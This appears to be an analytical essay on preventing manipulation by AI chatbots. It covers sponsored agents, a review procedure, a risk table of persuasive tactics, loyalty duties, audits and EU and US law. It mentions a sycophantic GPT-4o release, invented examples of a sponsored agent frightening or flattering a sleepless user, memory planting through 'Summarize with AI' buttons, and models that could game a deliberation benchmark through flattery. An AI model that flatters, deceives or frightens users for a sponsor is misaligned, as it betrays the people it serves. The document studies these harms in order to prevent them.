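Plaisance calls for more ethical deliberation about AI assistants but does not say who should deliberate or what should follow from it. In the copy of the column on QOSHE, Plaisance suggests starting with how far companies should personalise assistants and whether they should add time limits or pop-up warnings.

A company could discuss these questions for months and still release the product it had planned. Deliberation makes a difference only if it ends in a decision that binds the people who build and sell the chatbot, and if those people look for evidence against their own plans.

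### From a value to a requirement

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes an approach called design for values. Designers start from a value, such as not manipulating people, and work towards requirements that engineers can implement and test. In the conceptual stage, they decide what counts as manipulation. In the empirical stage, they find out how the people affected understand it, and in the design stage, they turn the results into specifications. They repeat the stages because a test may show that nobody can apply the definition they chose.

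How a team defines manipulation affects what it builds. If the team defines it as hidden influence, a label disclosing the influence seems to solve the problem. Klenk's counterexample is the "roach motel", a service so tiring to cancel that customers give up, even though they know what the company is doing. Klenk still prefers the account of manipulation as careless influence, now renamed "indifference", and suggests a way to apply it. The team works out what the chatbot would have written if the aim had been to show the user the relevant reasons, and compares that with what it did write. A large gap suggests that the company did not care about giving reasons.

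The check is harder than it sounds, because wording alone rarely shows whether a message is manipulative. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Klenk also worries that every generative AI system might count as manipulative on this account, which would make the account useless for telling good designs from bad ones. A team can reduce that risk by applying the check to decisions people make, such as what to put in the system prompt and which version to release.

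El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish outcome harms, which result from what a person is persuaded to do, from process harms, which come from the manipulation itself. Outcomes are hard for a developer to predict, because advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. A false claim of authority or an attempt to frighten someone is easier to find in a transcript, and developers can act on it before anyone has been hurt. Most of the team worked at Google, and they focus on remedies that developers can apply themselves rather than on regulation.

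### A procedure

These two approaches can be combined into a procedure for any feature that lets someone influence a chatbot's users:

1. The product team writes down who wants the user to do what, where that party's wishes enter the system, and what the user can see.
2. The team assesses the feature using at least two accounts of manipulation, hidden influence and careless influence, because they disagree about labelled advertisements and flattery.
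3. The team consults the people the feature will affect, including those it could harm most.
4. Specialists list the ways the feature could persuade people and rank them by risk.
5. Researchers test the feature against alternatives, one of which is leaving it out. They decide beforehand which results would stop the launch.
6. A reviewer who does not report to the product or sales team approves or blocks the launch and gives written reasons.
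7. The company keeps testing after the launch and repeats the review when the model, the sponsor or the format changes.

Sales staff should attend the first discussion, since they know what the company has promised the sponsor. The sponsor can supply evidence but should have no vote. A provider could consult customers by holding a forum where they deliberate about sponsored agents, instead of surveying people who have never thought about the matter. Hewitt and colleagues drew on a similar forum, run with Meta in 2023, in which 393 Americans deliberated about chatbots. One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations even without informing them.

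Users' opinions can't settle everything. Klenk imagines an AI system that persuades its users that covert influence is legitimate. It would be absurd for the designers to revise their definition of manipulation to match the users' new view.

El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that the tests in the fifth step have a model try to persuade volunteers to do something harmless, such as downloading a fake virus. They also propose red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, for example by getting it to frighten people. Software can then scan transcripts for the same tactics. They warn that human raters may miss manipulation or even reward it, since flattery is pleasant. The tests should therefore record what people chose, what they knew when they chose it, and whether they stood by it after a full explanation.

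Companies should also avoid automatically releasing whichever design wins a test. Klenk describes website software that compares several designs and adopts the one that sells the most. If that design relies on a dark pattern, the company has started manipulating its customers without anyone deciding to.

A reviewer should have the power to block a launch, because raising doubts alone may achieve nothing. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025, and the company released it anyway. The reviewer's pay should not depend on advertising revenue or usage. Only the board should be able to overrule the reviewer, and it should do so in writing so that an outside auditor can see how often this happens.

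### A sponsored agent for poor sleep

Suppose someone tells a chatbot at two in the morning that they have slept badly for three weeks and have a stressful new job, and a company that sells a sleep supplement wants to offer a sponsored agent in the conversation. OpenAI says it keeps advertisements away from health topics, but another provider might not. Poor sleep is also a borderline health topic, since a mattress company would probably call it a matter of comfort.

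The table applies the risk ranking by El-Sayed and colleagues to this agent. The examples are invented.

| Way of persuading | Risk | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Higher | Present itself as a sleep specialist |
| Manipulative strategies | Higher | Warn that another bad night could cost the user the new job |
| Seeming human | Intermediate | Claim to know how lonely a sleepless night feels |
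| Trust and rapport | Intermediate | Praise the user for finally taking their health seriously |
| Changing the options | Intermediate | Compare three sizes of the supplement and leave out seeing a doctor |
| Personalisation | Lower | Mention the new job when explaining why the supplement would help |

El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation low because relevant reasons respect a person's judgement. They would see nothing wrong with reminding someone who has had burnout why a break from work might help. But they add that personalisation can make other tactics more effective, such as frightening an anxious person. Here, the new job could be used as a relevant reason or to strengthen another tactic. The ranking, which they say is "not an exact science", is therefore best used to decide what to test first.

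The provider has four main choices, and some of them can be combined.

| Choice | Access | Revenue | Privacy | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the agent | Slightly less money for free use | Loses all income from this agent | The sponsor learns nothing | No sales pitch, but the user may miss a product they would want |
| Put it in a separate conversation | Helps to fund free use | Keeps most of the income | The sponsor sees what the user tells the agent | The user can compare its claims with the chatbot's own answer |
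| Label it within the same conversation | Helps to fund free use | Probably keeps the most income | The user may confide in the sponsor by mistake | The user knows who is paying, but not what the agent leaves out |
| Keep it out of health topics | Free use loses only the income from those topics | Loses some income | The provider must detect that a conversation is about health | Protects the user only when the filter works |

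Labelling alone is the weakest option. In the eBook experiment, most people chose a sponsored book even though they had read a warning and could see the labels. Stuff reported that some participants in the experiment with advertisements within replies said they had "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot. Tired users are unlikely to be more careful than these participants.

Separation is better because the chatbot has already given its own answer, which might mention caffeine, a doctor or cognitive behavioural therapy (a standard treatment for long-term insomnia). But the user may tell the sponsor's agent about drinking or depression, and the sponsor would then have that information. The agent would also have no commercial reason to mention a treatment its sponsor does not sell.

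Keeping advertisements away from certain topics depends on a filter that can recognize those topics. If the filter missed 1 percent of ChatGPT's estimated 40 million daily health questions, up to 400,000 a day would be open to advertising, since not all users see advertisements. The provider can reduce this number by also excluding doubtful cases, but it would then lose some harmless advertisements.

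Refusing is the best choice for this agent because the money at stake is small compared with the possible harm. If sleep conversations brought in as much as 1 percent of OpenAI's $1 billion in annualised advertising revenue, giving them up would cost less than a cent a year for each weekly user. The Center for Humane Technology also warns that what helps a chatbot assist someone also helps it influence them, and a sleepless person's worries are a good example. The provider could still allow a separate, labelled agent for someone who asks to compare mattresses and has not mentioned a health problem.

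This refusal restricts what the sponsor can buy, but users can still ask about the supplement or visit the company's website. Some people will call it paternalistic, since adults can decide for themselves whether to listen to a supplement company, but that objection would be much stronger if the chatbot refused to discuss supplements at all. The provider should reconsider if tests show that people who used a separate agent knew as much about other treatments, and were as likely to seek medical help, as those who did not.

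### A duty of loyalty

Ethical deliberation should also address what a provider owes its users in general, which reviews of individual launches do not settle. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold people's personal information as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies from using people's data or designing products in ways that conflict with those people's interests. Under such a duty, a chatbot provider could not use the sleepless user's confidences to sell them something, or let a sponsor's wishes shape the advice.

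Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people. Salespeople aren't prosecuted for flattering customers, but a stricter standard for chatbots may be justified because one instruction to a chatbot can affect millions of conversations, far more than any salesperson could have.

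Lina Khan and David Pozen object to the fiduciary proposal because directors already owe duties to shareholders. A company that earns its money by influencing users can't be loyal to both users and shareholders. Lawmakers could address this by giving the duty to users priority and listing practices that breach it. A vague duty would probably change little, because a company could describe almost any profitable feature as good for its users.

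Loyalty could also become overbearing if the provider decides what is good for people. For example, a chatbot might keep steering a student who wants a gaming computer towards a more sensible one. The duty should therefore be to serve the purposes that users state and would stand by. The chatbot should tell the student that the gaming computer has poor battery life, and then help them buy it.

### Independent audits

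Users cannot check whether a provider is loyal to them, so someone else has to. An auditor would need to test the chatbot's answers and have access to the company's contracts, live instructions and training records. The Center for Democracy & Technology's report *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026) could help auditors decide what to look for. It groups harmful designs under headings that include the exploitation of data and memory, misleading information, false emotional connection and coercive ways of making money.

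Automated tools could do some of the auditing. Zinke-Wehlmann cites a detector of dark patterns on screens with an F1 score of 0.88 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of real cases found. But most such tools cannot follow an interaction as it changes, which an audit of a chatbot requires. In another study in the review, language models asked for ordinary websites always included at least one deceptive design without being told to, so an auditor who looked only for bad intentions would have missed these designs.

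Companies can object that audits expose trade secrets and show attackers how their defences work. An auditor can keep the details confidential and publish only the findings, as financial auditors do. Keeping auditors independent is harder, because an auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the company. Small providers could not afford a full audit, so it makes most sense for chatbots that have many users or give advice on health or money.

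### Visible and editable memory

Some chatbots already let users see and delete their stored memories. A better design would also show the source of each memory, such as the user's own message, a link or a document. A user who sleeps badly might then find the memory "trusts this supplement brand" and see that it came from a "Summarize with AI" button. If the user deleted the memory "sleeps badly", the advertising system should delete that information too.

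Few people may ever open such a list, especially once it has hundreds of entries after a year of use. The chatbot can instead mention a memory, such as the student's bad back, when it affects an answer. Constant notices would be annoying, so the provider could limit them to memories that change which product or course of action the chatbot recommends.

Blocking all memories about health would protect people from misuse of that information, but someone with a long illness may reasonably want the chatbot to remember it. The provider can ask the user's permission before storing health information and keep it away from advertising.

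### Comparing influence with deliberation

DeliberationBench tests whether chatbots change people's opinions in roughly the way informed public deliberation does. About 44 percent of participants who discussed policy with a chatbot said it had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual opinions moved by an average of 0.94 points on American political questions and 1.30 on questions about AI.

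Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to train models to score well on agreement with the polls. A model could learn to produce the same changes of opinion by flattery or selective facts, and no one could then tell from the score how it persuades. Agreement with the polls is only a first sign that the influence is acceptable. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations, which is a reason for caution, though the increase was not significantly larger than in the control group.

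The benchmark also compares average changes across many proposals, so it could miss a bias on a single proposal. A model might match the polls on 64 proposals and favour its owner on the remaining one, and the overall association would hardly change. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences individually, and consider those that benefit the model's developer especially worrying. Identifying differences to investigate is probably the best use of the test. A difference alone does not prove manipulation, because a chatbot may have given people a relevant fact that the deliberation left out.

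Critics may still ask who gave a panel of citizens and experts the right to decide what others should think. Hewitt and colleagues reply that they are judging the process of influence, not the resulting opinions. This reply is only partly convincing, because the score depends on whether opinions moved in the same direction. They also acknowledge that organisers must choose the experts' material, that the approach comes from Western liberal democracy, and that all their data are American. Regulators therefore should not punish a company merely because its users disagree with a panel.

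A provider could run something similar to a deliberative poll on sleep supplements, which no existing poll covers. People who sleep badly would read balanced material, question doctors and pharmacists, and say what they would try first. If users of the sponsored agent chose the supplement far more often than this panel did, the reviewer would have a good reason to block it.

### What the law settles

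The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The wording has changed little since the 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote. The ban applies when all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour substantially by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
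3. As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances, again only if significant harm is involved. A chatbot that frightened someone into abandoning medical treatment could meet all four conditions, but one that secretly steered a student towards a slightly worse laptop would probably fail the last. The Act's preamble says that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

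Krook doubts that the Act will prevent harm that builds up over months of conversation, even though it covers accumulated harm in principle. A chatbot could make a depressed person worse through many exchanges that each look trivial, and it would be hard to show which one changed a decision. Krook is also sceptical of the Act's duty to tell people they are talking to an AI, because people can become attached to a chatbot anyway, and some evidence suggests such labels increase trust.

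Consumer law covers more of the ordinary cases. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the current Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling by any trader who targets consumers in the EU. It already prohibits hiding the commercial purpose of a message and selling a higher place in search results without disclosing the payment. A provider that secretly sold recommendations would therefore face serious legal trouble in Europe, even if nobody suffered significant harm.

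The document is a proposal, published on 11 November 2026, to replace that directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The regulation would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whatever the company's business model, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). One example, from The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026), is a false claim that a product is nearly sold out. Fines could reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

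One article particularly relevant to the sleep case would prohibit advertisements targeted by profiling that uses sensitive data, including health data. A remark about three weeks of poor sleep could well count as health data, although a company might argue that it had matched the advertisement to the conversation without profiling anyone. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's preferred option once included a broader ban on personalised advertisements that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the article does not contain that broader ban.

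The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Its effect on AI agents is unclear. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) includes agents that act on people's behalf among the problems the proposal addresses, while *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough from such agents. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the AI Act clearly applies to agents, but it is uncertain whether the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does. Two Italian authorities already disagree about whether the Digital Services Act applies.

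In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and the Commission does not have to prove intent. This covers advertisements disguised as independent advice. It also gives OpenAI's promise of answer independence some legal force, because a company that breaks a public promise about its product may be deceiving its customers. But the law does much less to restrict a chatbot that flatters people without making false claims.

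Some states have added narrower rules. A 2025 Utah law requires mental health chatbots to clearly identify any advertisement and its sponsor. It also bars the company from using what people type to choose or tailor advertisements, except advertisements for the chatbot itself. If the sleepless user were talking to such a chatbot in Utah, the company could not offer them an agent because they had mentioned poor sleep. A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the law, even if the user types the same words. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with disclosing that the user is talking to an AI, preventing suicide and protecting minors, not with sponsored advice.

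### Habits for users, employers and schools

Experiments on how chatbots can be influenced support a few habits: checking the chatbot's memory for unfamiliar entries, writing one's own prompts, asking for a neutral comparison table and tracing important claims to their source. Several websites may be repeating a single page, as happened with the hot-dog champion, so users should look for a source that found the information independently. This evidence concerns how the influence works, and nobody appears to have tested whether people who adopt these habits make better decisions over a year.

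Unlike individual staff, employers can search company email for links that contain pre-written prompts, restrict which sites' prompts staff use, and tell staff what the chatbot's instructions say and who can read the conversations. This disclosure matters most when the employer has an interest in the answer, as with Lachman's nurse and the extra shifts. The employer should keep such a chatbot out of decisions about pay and hours, or at least direct staff to independent advice.

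Schools can teach the same habits, but their advice often concerns emotional attachment. WRDSB, a Canadian school board, tells students that chatbots are not human and that constant affirmation can lead to one-sided emotional bonds. This is sensible, though the board offers no evidence that the warning protects students. A more practical lesson could give a class two laptop recommendations, one of them secretly sponsored, and ask what each leaves out. Testing the students again a few months later would show whether the lesson lasted.

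Careful users can protect themselves only partly. Checking ten answers a day for three minutes each takes half an hour, which may be more time than the chatbot saved. In one pair of experiments, warning people about AI persuasion removed only about half of its effect. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises the EU's proposal for still leaving too much of the work to users. Users can check a laptop's weight or a supplement's ingredients, but they can't read a sponsor's contract or find out what a company rewarded in training.
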